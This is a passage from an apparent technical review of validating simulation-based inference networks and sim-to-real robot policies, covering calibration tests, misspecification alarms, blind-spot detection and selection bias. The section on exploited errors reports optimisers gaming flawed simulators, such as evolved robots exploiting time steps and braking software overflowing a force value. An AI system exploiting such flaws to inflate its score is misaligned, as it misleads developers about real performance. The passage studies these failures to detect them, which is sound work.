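
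The method needs only samples and distances, so it works in high dimensions. Lemos and colleagues tried it on reconstructing the 256 pixel values of a galaxy's image from light distorted by another galaxy's gravity. With 500 simulations, they could distinguish an exact sampler from a slightly biased one.

A network that returns the prior also passes TARP if the reference points are independent of the data. The network failed when Lemos and colleagues placed each point near the first measurement in its dataset. They prove that a posterior is exact if its coverage is correct for every rule for placing the points. A real test uses only a few rules, so passing it does not prove that the posterior is exact.

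TARP results are usually plotted as a curve of actual coverage against stated coverage, with the diagonal as the ideal. Lemos and colleagues show that when posteriors are too narrow, the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, because the truth tends to be either closer to the reference point than nearly all the samples or farther away than nearly all of them. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) reports a curve close to the diagonal but explains that a curve below it would mean overconfidence, a rule that suits ordinary coverage plots but not TARP curves.

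### Testing near the observed data

All these tests average over the whole prior, but a scientist with one dataset wants to know whether the network is right for that dataset. Errors elsewhere in the prior may not matter, and an error near that dataset may be too rare to affect the average.

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the rank test to this question. They draw θ* from the posterior for the observed data instead of the prior, and simulate new data using θ*. They then compute a second posterior from the observed and new data combined, and rank θ* among its samples. If the computation is right, these ranks are uniform too. In the normal example, a measurement y₁ and a simulated second measurement y₂ should give the posterior N((y₁ + y₂)/3, 1/3). The test can be used on an inference network only if the network accepts datasets of different sizes.

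In one case study, Säilynoja and colleagues compared two mathematically equivalent ways of coding a model of 50 groups with five observations each. Both passed the ordinary test with 500 repeats. In the new test, one version failed on a dataset whose groups differed widely, and the other failed on a dataset whose groups were nearly alike. Their conventional sampling algorithm had to run again for every repeat, but with an amortised network the extra computation is negligible.

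*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) trains a classifier to distinguish simulated datasets paired with their true parameters from the same datasets paired with samples from the network. If the classifier does no better than chance at the observed dataset, it has found no error there. If it does better, its output shows which parameter values the network makes too likely or too unlikely. But a poorly trained classifier may miss an error.

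None of these local tests would detect the instrument's offset, because although they start from real data, they compare the network only with the simulator's model of that data.

### Overconfident networks

In 2021, Hermans and colleagues tested how often inference methods of the time were overconfident. They used seven problems, including gravitational waves and a simulated epidemic, with training sets of about 1,000 to 131,000 simulations. For each amortised method and training size, they trained five networks, then measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. Every method, amortised or not, produced overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. This happened more often with few training simulations, but using many did not always prevent it.

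Averaging the posteriors of five independently trained networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, though the coverage was sometimes still too low. Hermans and colleagues argued that scientists should prefer intervals that are too wide over ones that are too narrow, because a narrow interval can wrongly rule out the truth. They also recommended amortised methods for sensitive work. Testing the coverage of a method that fits one dataset at a time means repeating the whole fit hundreds of times. In their study, this took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for an amortised method.

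*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes ways to reduce overconfidence. Balancing adds a penalty during training that favours posteriors that are calibrated or too wide. Falkiewicz and colleagues instead penalised poor coverage directly, which takes more computation. Delaunoy also tested Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the network's weights. They were rarely overconfident, even with only about ten training simulations, but could need orders of magnitude more simulations to become as informative as an ordinary network. Neither balancing nor Bayesian networks guarantee adequate coverage.

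Developers can also correct the intervals after training by measuring coverage on new simulated cases and finding which stated level gives the coverage they want. In the normal example, the network with half the right standard deviation needs intervals twice as wide, so a user who wants 90% coverage would use its 99.9% interval. Conformal prediction, which Patel and colleagues applied to inference networks, chooses the region's size in a similar way and guarantees coverage with a finite number of test cases. The guarantee is for average coverage over cases from the simulator, so coverage can be lower for individual datasets. It also doesn't hold if real data come from a different distribution. For the instrument with the offset, the correction would have to use real measurements, which a later section covers.

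### The counterpart for policies

A robot policy returns actions instead of a posterior, so it has no ranks to plot. Its developers rely on in-simulator tests instead.

The simplest held-out test runs the policy on seeds that were not used in training. A seed is a number that fixes all of a simulator's random draws, such as the position of a drawer and the noise in the camera image. New seeds produce new drawers from the same ranges, so a policy that memorised its training drawers will do worse on them. Holding out settings is a harder test. If the handles in the simulator vary from 60 to 120 cm in height, developers can remove those between 85 and 95 cm from training and test on them afterwards. They can also hold out combinations, such as stiff drawers with low handles. A policy that fails on these held-out settings or combinations has learned separate cases but not what connects them.

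As with coverage, a good average can hide a local failure. Suppose a policy opens the drawers with the lowest handles only 20% of the time and all other drawers 99% of the time. If the low-handled drawers make up one in 20, the policy still scores 95%. Breaking the score down by setting reveals the problem, provided each group contains enough trials.

Training is also partly random, because the network's starting weights and the experience it gathers differ from run to run. A team that wants to claim that its training method works should therefore repeat the training. Suppose it makes k training runs and tests each resulting policy on m simulated attempts. If σ is the standard deviation of the true success rate between runs and p is the average success rate, the standard error of the measured average is about

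√(σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(km)).

The standard error is 2.4 percentage points for five runs of 200 attempts each, with a success rate of 90% and a standard deviation between runs (σ) of five points. Increasing the attempts to 10,000 per run reduces it only to 2.2 points, whereas using ten runs of 200 attempts reduces it to 1.7.

A team that deploys one finished policy needs that policy's own score rather than an average over other runs. But the spread between runs matters when the team retrains. After the engineers add the damper to their drawer simulator and retrain, the new policy may be worse than the old one at ordinary drawers simply because of chance variation between training runs. They therefore need to repeat the earlier tests as well as test the drawers with dampers.

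## Detecting real inputs that the simulator did not cover

Calibration tests work only on simulated data, as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Once a system is in use, developers often have many real inputs but few true answers. For example, an instrument may log thousands of readings of quantities whose true values are unknown. Developers can still compare the real inputs with the simulated ones. A difference means the system may be processing data unlike any it trained on.

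### Silent failure

A wrong simulator harms any method of inference, but it can harm an amortised network in an additional way. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way to sample from a posterior, starts afresh from the assumed model for each dataset and, if it converges, returns that model's posterior, however badly the model describes reality. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, explains that a network lacks this guarantee. The network learned from examples, and for data unlike them it may return a distribution that is not the posterior of the assumed model or any other.

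In the normal example, where y = θ + ε, simulated readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Suppose a power surge produces a reading of 10, about seven standard deviations from the mean. MCMC would return N(5, 1/2), which at least follows from the stated assumptions. The network was never trained on a reading near 10, so it might return N(5, 1/2) or a narrow distribution around 9. Either output would look like an ordinary posterior, and no error message would appear. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) calls this a "silent failure" and gives the example of a flood simulator fitted to past storms. For a rare Category 5 hurricane, a network trained on that simulator can confidently infer parameters that underestimate the peak surge.

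### An alarm built into the network

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, proposed an alarm that needs no real data during training. Their system has two parts. A summary network h compresses a dataset x into a short list of numbers, and an inference network q turns that list into a posterior. They train both parts together to minimise

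E[−log q(θ | h(x))] + γ MMD²(h(x), N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate posteriors. The second, with weight γ, pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard normal distribution. Developers can then check whether the summaries of real data follow the same distribution.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It uses a kernel κ(a, b), a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For distributions P and Q,

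MMD²(P, Q) = E[κ(p, p′)] + E[κ(q, q′)] − 2E[κ(p, q)],

where p and p′ are independent draws from P, and q and q′ are independent draws from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. With a suitable kernel, they cancel only then.

For the instrument that reads two units too high, dividing all readings by 1.41 gives simulated readings that follow N(0, 1) and real readings that follow N(1.41, 1). With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the average similarity is 0.577 within each group and 0.414 between them, so MMD² is 0.577 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.414, or about 0.33.

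Two finite samples will differ somewhat even if they come from the same distribution, so the alarm needs a threshold:

1. Simulate a large reference set and compute its summaries.
2. Simulate many more batches, each with as many datasets as the real batch, and compute the MMD between each batch and the reference set.
3. Set the threshold at the value that 95% of these batches stay below.
4. Compute the MMD for the real batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

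With a correct simulator, this procedure raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real differences but also raise more false alarms.

### Why alarms need batches

An offset of 2 is 1.4 standard deviations for a single reading. A test that flags the most extreme 5% of simulated readings would flag 29% of the offset ones. The mean of 50 readings has a standard error of 1.41/√50 = 0.2, so the same offset is 10 standard errors and detection is practically certain. Averaging seven readings would give a 96% chance of detection. An offset of 0.2 would take about 650 readings to detect with a 95% chance.

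The readings must come from different objects. If an engineer measures one object 50 times, all the readings share the same θ, and their mean has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/50) = 1.01 across simulated objects. The offset is then only two standard deviations, because an object with a high θ would also produce high readings.

### Testing the alarm

In one experiment, Schmitt and colleagues used a standard model of reaction times, which treats a decision as noisy evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. The network inferred five parameters from 10 summaries. To create a simulation gap, they contaminated 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, very slow responses, or both, producing 100 datasets of each kind. They then compared the network's posteriors with those from MCMC using the same uncontaminated model.

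| Contamination | MMD between network and MCMC posteriors | MMD between test and simulated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The two measures rise together, so the alarm tracked the network's error well here. MCMC used the same wrong model, so the middle column shows only the error that the network added, not how far either method was from the true parameters.

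In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues took a simulator of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany, removed one component at a time, and measured how often the alarm detected data from the altered simulator.

| Missing component | Detected from one time series | From two | From five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| Observation model | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
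| "Carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

They then tested Germany's reported cases from 1 March to 21 April 2020. The test raised no alarm, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because Germany supplied only one time series, and with one series the test failed to detect the missing carrier stage 37% of the time. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, object more generally that the MMD estimate is noisy without many independent datasets, which people modelling a pandemic are unlikely to have.

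The alarm also depends on what information the summaries preserve. In a simpler test, Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to infer a two-dimensional mean from 100 observations, a task for which two summaries are enough. With two summaries, the alarm detected a wrong prior but missed a wrong noise level and contaminated observations, while with four it detected all three. But the network with four summaries also made larger errors when the noise level was wrong. A richer summary may therefore improve the alarm while making the network more prone to error when the simulator is wrong.

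A higher MMD does not always mean a larger error. In a test on handwriting, a network learned to infer the style of the digits 0 to 4 from images. On the digits 5 to 9, the MMD rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7, and the network's errors were about seven to nine times larger. But the digit 9, which had the highest MMD, had the smallest error of the five new digits. In a second version of the test, the network also received the digit's label. Extreme styles of familiar digits then had a much lower MMD than nines (0.17 against 2.47) but a larger error (0.90 against 0.69).

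### Other ways to compare real and simulated data

| Check | Real inputs needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive check | One dataset | Depends on a posterior that may be wrong |
| Neural evidence estimation | One dataset | Struggles with high-dimensional data |
| Real-versus-simulated classifier | Enough to train and test it | Reacts to irrelevant differences |
| Distortion tests | One dataset | Cover only the distortions someone has programmed |

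A posterior predictive check draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new data from them, and compares the results with the real data. This check can be weak. In the normal example, the posterior N(y/2, 1/2) predicts that a repeat reading will follow N(y/2, 3/2). The original reading falls outside the central 95% of that prediction only if it is above 4.8 or below −4.8. This happens for about 2% of readings from the offset instrument, whereas the direct comparison with simulated readings caught 29%. The check misses so many because the posterior has already moved towards the reading, so part of the offset appears as a high θ. Setting the threshold from simulated cases would fix this particular weakness.

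Checking a repeat reading against the posterior's prediction would not fix a wrong posterior. After the power surge, the exact posterior predicts a repeat reading of about 5, give or take 1.2, so the reading of 10 fails the check. If the network wrongly returns a narrow distribution around 9, the same reading passes. Schmitt and colleagues warn that posteriors can look legitimate when the simulator is wrong, which makes checks based on them unreliable.

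Chatha and colleagues found a related problem with using predictive error to choose between models. They simulated small outbreaks with a standard epidemic model and fitted five models to them, including the true one. A false model, in which the risk of infection did not depend on how many people were infected, had about half the true model's average squared error. That model had the lowest error in 90% of trials and another false model had the lowest in the rest, so choosing by lowest error would never have selected the true model. Models whose predictions vary little seem to score better on this measure.

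Their alternative, neural evidence estimation, trains a network on simulated datasets to estimate p(x), the probability density that the simulator gives to a dataset x, averaged over the prior. It does not use a posterior. They calculate the share of simulated datasets with a lower density than the real one, and raise an alarm if that share is below a threshold such as 5%. In the same simulated outbreaks, with a correction for testing five models, this alarm rejected the false model described earlier 42% of the time and the true one 3.6% of the time. It rejected a model with waning immunity only 3.7% of the time, probably because slow waning produces outbreaks that look the same as the true model's.

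They also tested the alarm on a 1971 influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha, where 273 of 284 islanders fell ill and 92 of them had two attacks. They had to compress 59 daily counts into 20 averages because densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions. After they corrected for testing seven models, the alarm rejected none of them at the 5% level, including one that made reinfection impossible.

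A density test can also miss data that are too ordinary. If the instrument in the normal example breaks and always reads exactly 0, every reading has the highest possible density, so the test never flags one. A batch comparison using MMD would detect the missing variation.

Developers can also train a classifier, the tool L-C2ST uses, to tell real inputs from simulated ones. Accuracy near 50% on inputs held out of its training means that it found no difference, though it can miss one if the sample is small. For the offset instrument, the best possible classifier labels every reading above 1 as real and is right 76% of the time. Chatha and colleagues used a similar test to check their density network. They accepted the network if a classifier was at most 60% accurate at telling its artificial outbreaks from the simulator's.

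*Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger, 2024) describes a method that needs no real training data. It distorts simulated data in chosen ways and trains networks to recognise the distortions. The networks can then show where a single real observation departs from the simulator. One demonstration ran 303 tests on a 100-point signal and corrected for the higher chance of a false alarm that comes with running many tests. On data from the first detected gravitational wave, the method found no significant distortion.

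### Errors that leave the inputs unchanged

Even a correct alarm gives little information about the error in the network's answer. Suppose real readings average 2 instead of 0. If the instrument has an offset of 2, the network's estimates are 1 too high on average. If the instrument is fine and the real quantities average 2, the estimates are 1 too low. The readings follow N(2, 2) in both cases, so it is impossible to determine from them alone whether the estimates should be corrected up or down. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) likewise notes that the gap between real and simulated inputs does not by itself determine whether a meaningful correction is possible.

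An error can also leave the inputs completely unchanged. Suppose someone has wired the instrument backwards:

y = −θ + ε.

If θ follows N(0, 1), so does −θ, and real readings therefore follow N(0, 2), exactly as in the simulator. The correct posterior is now N(−y/2, 1/2), but the network still returns N(y/2, 1/2), so its mean always has the wrong sign. Its 90% intervals contain the true θ only 54% of the time. Its mean squared error is 2.5, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

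No test that uses only the readings can detect the wrong wiring, even with a billion readings. The readings have the same distribution whether the wiring is right or wrong, so the test raises an alarm equally often in both cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the same argument applies to tests that make random choices. More unlabelled inputs give a better estimate of the input distribution but cannot show how answers relate to inputs. But a single reference object with a known θ of 2 would probably expose the wrong wiring, because its reading would be near −2.

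Developers can estimate accuracy on unlabelled real inputs if they make assumptions. For example, if the relationship between inputs and answers is the same in the simulator and the world, they can do this by giving more weight to simulated cases that resemble the real inputs. The backwards instrument violates this assumption, and developers cannot detect the violation from its readings. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on unlabelled real data can be determined only if the assumptions, the training data and the real inputs together allow only one possible relationship between inputs and answers.

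Less artificial cases are common. If a simulator assumes that half of all infections are reported when the real share is a quarter, a real outbreak will produce about the same early case counts as a simulated one half its size, and a network will estimate half the true number of infections. Chatha and colleagues faced this problem on Tristan da Cunha, where either low infectiousness or under-reporting could explain a small count. In the drawer example, a closed drawer looks the same on camera with or without a damper inside, so an alarm that monitors only the camera cannot warn the robot before it pulls. An alarm that monitors force might warn it once the drawer starts to move.

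### Alarms about harmless differences

With enough data, an alarm will also go off for differences too small to matter. If the instrument's offset is 0.02, the mean of a million readings will be 14 standard errors from zero, but the network's estimates will be only 0.01 too high, which is small compared with its posterior standard deviation of 0.71. A classifier might distinguish real camera images from simulated ones almost perfectly by their pixel noise, even if that noise has no effect on the robot's actions.

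Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, show how often flagged answers are still useful. They flag a dataset if its summaries are farther from the average simulated summary than the 95th percentile of simulated datasets. This flagged 481 of 10,000 new datasets from the training simulator, about the expected 5%, and the network's answers for those looked good. It also flagged 1,313 of 8,526 real datasets on mouse behaviour and 1,502 of 15,000 on human decisions. Reweighting the network's samples (explained in a later section) was enough to recover the assumed model's posterior for 93% of the flagged mouse datasets and 55% of the flagged human ones. Many of the network's answers were therefore close to that posterior, but this does not show that the assumed model was right about mice or people.

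If developers can identify a difference between simulated and real inputs, they can add it to the simulator and see whether the answers change. For instance, they can add realistic pixel noise to simulated images and measure the robot's success rate again. They also need true answers for some real cases, and should collect them for a random sample as well as for the flagged cases. If they checked only flagged cases, they would find the backwards wiring only through false alarms.

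## Finding the failures that the simulator hides

An alarm that monitors a system's inputs cannot detect a failure if the dangerous case looks like an ordinary one. Developers need other ways to find these blind spots, where a system errs without warning because its simulator omitted or misrepresented something.

A simulator may lack a variable. If it has no locks, a locked drawer and an unlocked one look the same to the policy, which pulls both. The simulator may also get a mechanism wrong, such as how a drawer with a damper resists being pulled. Finally, the policy may learn to exploit an error during training, as in the earlier example of the finger that sinks into the handle. Exploited errors also begin as missing variables or wrong mechanisms, but they always raise the simulated score.

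### Missing variables

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the policy treats an ambulance like any other vehicle, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator would not help, because the car would still never encounter an ambulance.

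Their definition starts from the fact that many real states can look like one simulated state. Let π(s) be the action the policy takes in simulated state s. Let A(r, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in real state r, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then s is a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state r that looks like s.

Suppose an overseer watches the car and labels each action acceptable or unacceptable. If the overseer is right, one "unacceptable" label proves that the state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out, because the dangerous version of the state may not have come up yet. If one in 50 of the vehicles that look alike to the policy is an ambulance, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the car will meet 50 of them without meeting an ambulance. It would have to meet 149 to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

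The overseer can give labels by correcting the agent as it acts, or by demonstrating the task while the agent records where it would have acted differently. These differences are weaker evidence than corrections because both actions may be acceptable, so the overseer can review them afterwards and rule out the harmless ones.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined conflicting labels with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a common method for noisy labels. It first averages the labels for each state to estimate which states are blind spots, then uses those estimates to calculate how often blind spots and safe states receive each label. It revises the estimates using those rates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For corrections and reviewed demonstrations, the researchers also built in the assumption that a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label.

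They then trained a classifier on the results to predict blind spots among states that nobody had labelled. When the classifier flags a state, the agent asks the overseer what to do. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. A robot can learn to be careful with filing cabinets if only filing cabinets have locks, but no classifier can predict which drawers are locked if the locks are scattered at random among identical-looking drawers.

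One of the two tests used FlappyBird, a video game in which the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. In the training version, the agent earned small rewards for flying high. In a second version, it lost 100 points for flying high near copper pipes, and it could not see what a pipe was made of. The table gives results for a lenient overseer, who objected only to the more serious mistakes.

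| How the agent decided when to ask | Reward in the second version | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.7 | 100% |
| Classifier trained on corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Classifier trained on unreviewed demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Classifier trained on reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% |

Corrections removed more than half of the loss with few requests for help. Reviewed demonstrations did worse than no help, although the review had made their labels more accurate. The demonstrator flew low past copper pipes from the start, so the demonstrations contained no examples of flying dangerously high, only early moments when the agent would have started to climb. The lenient overseer marked these moments as acceptable because the climb was not yet dangerous. The agent therefore didn't ask for help, flew high, and reached states for which it had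 no labels. The unreviewed demonstrations did better because their false alarms made the agent ask earlier. This explains why reviewed demonstrations failed to help, but not why they did worse than no help. The few requests may have come at bad moments, or the difference may be due to chance.

The same problem appeared in the other game, where the agent had to catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit but could not tell them apart. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored each classifier from 0 to 1, combining the share of blind spots it found with the share of its flags that were correct. With a lenient overseer, classifiers trained on randomly chosen states scored 0.70 on unlabelled states, compared with 0.52 for those trained on corrections and 0.15 for those trained on reviewed demonstrations. Random states gave the best coverage, but a person cannot easily supervise a real car in randomly chosen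 situations.

In these experiments, the "real world" was a modified game and the overseer was a program that knew the best action. The same group later relaxed some of these assumptions. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) allowed the helper to have blind spots too, and trained models to decide whether the helper or the agent should act. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) tried imperfect demonstrators in the fruit game. Their demonstrations were more varied, which raised the classifier's score on unlabelled states from 0.26 to 0.40. Even with this better classifier, the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10, because the system underestimated how common blind spots were and asked for help about half as often.

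The 2020 paper also improved learning from corrections. An overseer normally steers the agent away before it reaches the worst states, so those states never receive labels. The researchers predicted where the agent would have gone next and labelled those states unacceptable too, which raised the agent's reward in both games. They used the same two games and left tests with human overseers, cars and robots to future work. They expect human overseers to react late, which would attach some labels to the wrong action.

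### Exploited errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly keep the best-scoring candidates and vary them. In one, Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so their lowest cells sank into the ground during the long steps before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to increase the minimum body size, change the time-step rule and add damping on contact with the ground.

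In another case, from 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Fixing one error may only lead the search to another. Punch and a group of physicists used a search algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results broke a different physical law.

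These stories show that exploitation happens in many kinds of simulator, but a collection of memorable cases cannot show how often. A strange solution may also be legitimate. When Cully and colleagues looked for a way to make a six-legged robot walk without its feet touching the ground, the algorithm flipped the robot onto its back and had it walk on its elbows.

Developers can look for exploitation by watching the policy and by recording quantities that its score leaves out, such as how deeply a finger sinks into a handle. They can also rerun the policy with a shorter time step. If the success rate drops sharply, the policy's success probably depended on the numerical method. These checks are less useful for errors that look physically plausible, such as extra grip from a slightly too high friction coefficient.

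### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the best of many policies by simulated score also inflates that score, even if none of them was trained to exploit anything. Suppose 100 policies each succeed in 70% of real attempts. Their simulated success rates differ from 70% by independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each policy is tested in enough simulated attempts to make sampling noise negligible. The best score is then 70% plus the largest of the 100 errors.

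For N standard normal draws, the probability that all are below z is Φ(z)ᴺ. The average of the largest is therefore

m(N) = ∫ z N φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz,

where φ is the standard normal density. For N = 100 this is about 2.51, so the best simulated score averages

0.70 + 2.51 × 0.05 ≈ 0.83.

The chosen policy still succeeds only 70% of the time. The best score would average 0.78 with 10 policies and 0.86 with 1,000. More trials would have reduced the bias in the earlier example of choosing among ten checkpoints, but more simulated attempts would not help here because the errors come from the simulator.

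Selection can still be worthwhile. If the real success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.70, the winner scores about 0.88 in simulation and succeeds about 79% of the time in reality, compared with the average of 70%.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a related bias during training with domain randomisation. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average simulated reward of policy θ over n randomly drawn simulator settings. The simulation optimisation bias is

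b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over all policies. It cannot be negative, because on any particular set of settings, the best policy for that set scores at least as well as the policy that is best overall. It shrinks on average as n grows.

Nobody can calculate b exactly, so Muratore and colleagues compare policies trained on different settings:

1. Train a candidate policy on one random set of simulator settings.
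2. Draw several new sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the reference's own settings, with the same starting positions and noise. Record how far the candidate falls short.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average shortfall. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, start again with more settings.

If each reference policy is the best possible for its settings, the expected shortfall equals b plus the candidate's true distance from the overall best policy. A small expected shortfall then means that both are small. But the training algorithm may not find the best policy, and a weak reference makes the candidate look better than it is.

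They tested the resulting policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single simulator setting failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole, though they had solved both tasks in simulation. Most policies trained with domain randomisation worked, including those from another randomised method without the bias estimate, so the trials are stronger evidence for randomisation than for the estimate.

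The estimate also assumes that the real machine's parameters fall within the randomised range. Every policy did worse on the cart than expected. The researchers attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear.

### Testing in a second simulator

Developers can train a policy in one simulator and test it in another built on different assumptions to look for errors that all of the first simulator's settings share. A policy that relies on sinking the robot's finger into the handle should fail in a simulator that models contact differently. A later section covers similar tests that climate scientists run across climate models.

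Let R be a policy's real performance and let simulators A and B overrate it by E_A and E_B. The difference between its two scores is

(R + E_A) − (R + E_B) = E_A − E_B.

If the two simulators give very different scores, at least one of them is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Matching scores show only that the two errors are equal. For example, if both simulators leave out a damper, both scores will be too high by about the same amount.

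A second simulator can also reduce selection bias. If its errors are independent of the first's, the winner among the 100 policies will average its true score of 0.70 in the second simulator. If the errors have the same spread but a correlation of 0.8, the winner will average 0.80, and most of the bias will remain. The second score also stops being an independent check if the team uses it to choose the policy.

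Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested this approach on a real humanoid robot. They trained walking policies in the simulator Isaac Gym and chose 13 versions saved after training had levelled off. They ranked these versions by their scores in a second simulator, MuJoCo, and separately by their scores on the real robot as it stepped in place. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The training scores correlated negatively with the real-robot ranking. The MuJoCo scores correlated positively, but below 0.25, so they would have been a poor guide to which version to deploy.

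In another test, five policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The second simulator replaced these objects with pushes to the robot's ankles and feet. The simulated and real rankings matched perfectly on a reward that covered several aspects of walking, but had a correlation of −0.3 on one that covered only stability. Five policies are too few for a firm conclusion about either reward, but the difference suggests that simulated and real rankings should be compared on the measure that will guide the decision.

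### When equally good networks disagree

The same kind of test exposed problems in a network that infers properties of the universe from the positions of more than 100,000 galaxies. The network was trained on 20,000 simulated galaxy catalogues, each reduced to 3,677 summary numbers. Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025) describe the problems and a partial remedy in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*.

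| Test set | Gravity simulations | Identifying clumps of dark matter | Catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as in training | Same method | 500 |
| 1 | Same as in training | Different method | 500 |
| 2 | Different | Different method | 1,000 |

Test set 1 also used a simpler rule for placing galaxies in the clumps. On test sets 1 and 2, the network gave biased estimates of σ₈, a measure of how unevenly matter is spread through the universe. Its estimates of the other parameters had no serious problems.

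Researchers do not know the true σ₈ for the real survey, but they noticed another warning sign: several networks with different designs had performed about equally well on held-out simulations, yet gave substantially different posteriors for the real galaxies. Pierre and colleagues measure these differences with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They average it over all pairs of networks and compare the result with its usual value on simulated data.

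For two normal distributions with the same variance v and means m₁ and m₂, the divergence is (m₁ − m₂)²/(2v). Suppose that after the power surge in the earlier instrument example, one network returns N(5, 1/2) and another returns N(9, 1/2). The divergence is then 16. On ordinary readings, their means might differ by only 0.1, which gives a divergence of 0.01.

Disagreement between the networks is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true answer and can work with a single real dataset. But agreement is weak evidence that the networks are right. If the instrument reads two units too high, most readings still fall within the range the networks trained on, so well-trained networks will return nearly the same posterior, with the same bias.

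Pierre and colleagues addressed the two problems separately. They first compared test sets 0 and 1, which had the same true parameters, and removed every summary number whose average differed between the sets by more than one standard deviation. This removed just under half of the numbers, some of which differed by as much as 12 standard deviations. They then retrained the networks to transform the remaining numbers so that the real survey looked more like the simulations, using a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy. They chose the weakest penalty that made the networks' results for the real survey agree.

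Afterwards, the estimates of σ₈ were consistent across all three test sets. Test set 2 is the best evidence, because the researchers had not used it to choose which numbers to remove. The new agreement about the real survey is much weaker evidence, because they had chosen the penalty to produce it. An excessive penalty would also make the networks agree, by removing so much information from the data that they would return the prior. To check for this, the researchers narrowed the prior for the density of matter, and the estimate did not move towards the new prior's centre. The method has to be repeated for each new observation, and it makes it harder to tell which physical features the result depends on.

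The main objection to such tests is that simulators share errors. Test set 1 used the same gravity simulations as the training data, so it could not reveal a mistake in them. Test set 2 used different ones, but all three sets relied on simulated gravity followed by a program that looked for clumps of dark matter. An error in that general approach could affect every set. Pierre and colleagues therefore treat passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient, and say that their correction is no substitute for a better simulator.

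### Automated search for failures

Random tests rarely find rare failures. Suppose a policy fails only on drawers that are both low and stiff, where it fails half the time, and such drawers appear in 1 in 1,000 simulated attempts. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 random attempts will produce an average of 0.5 failures.

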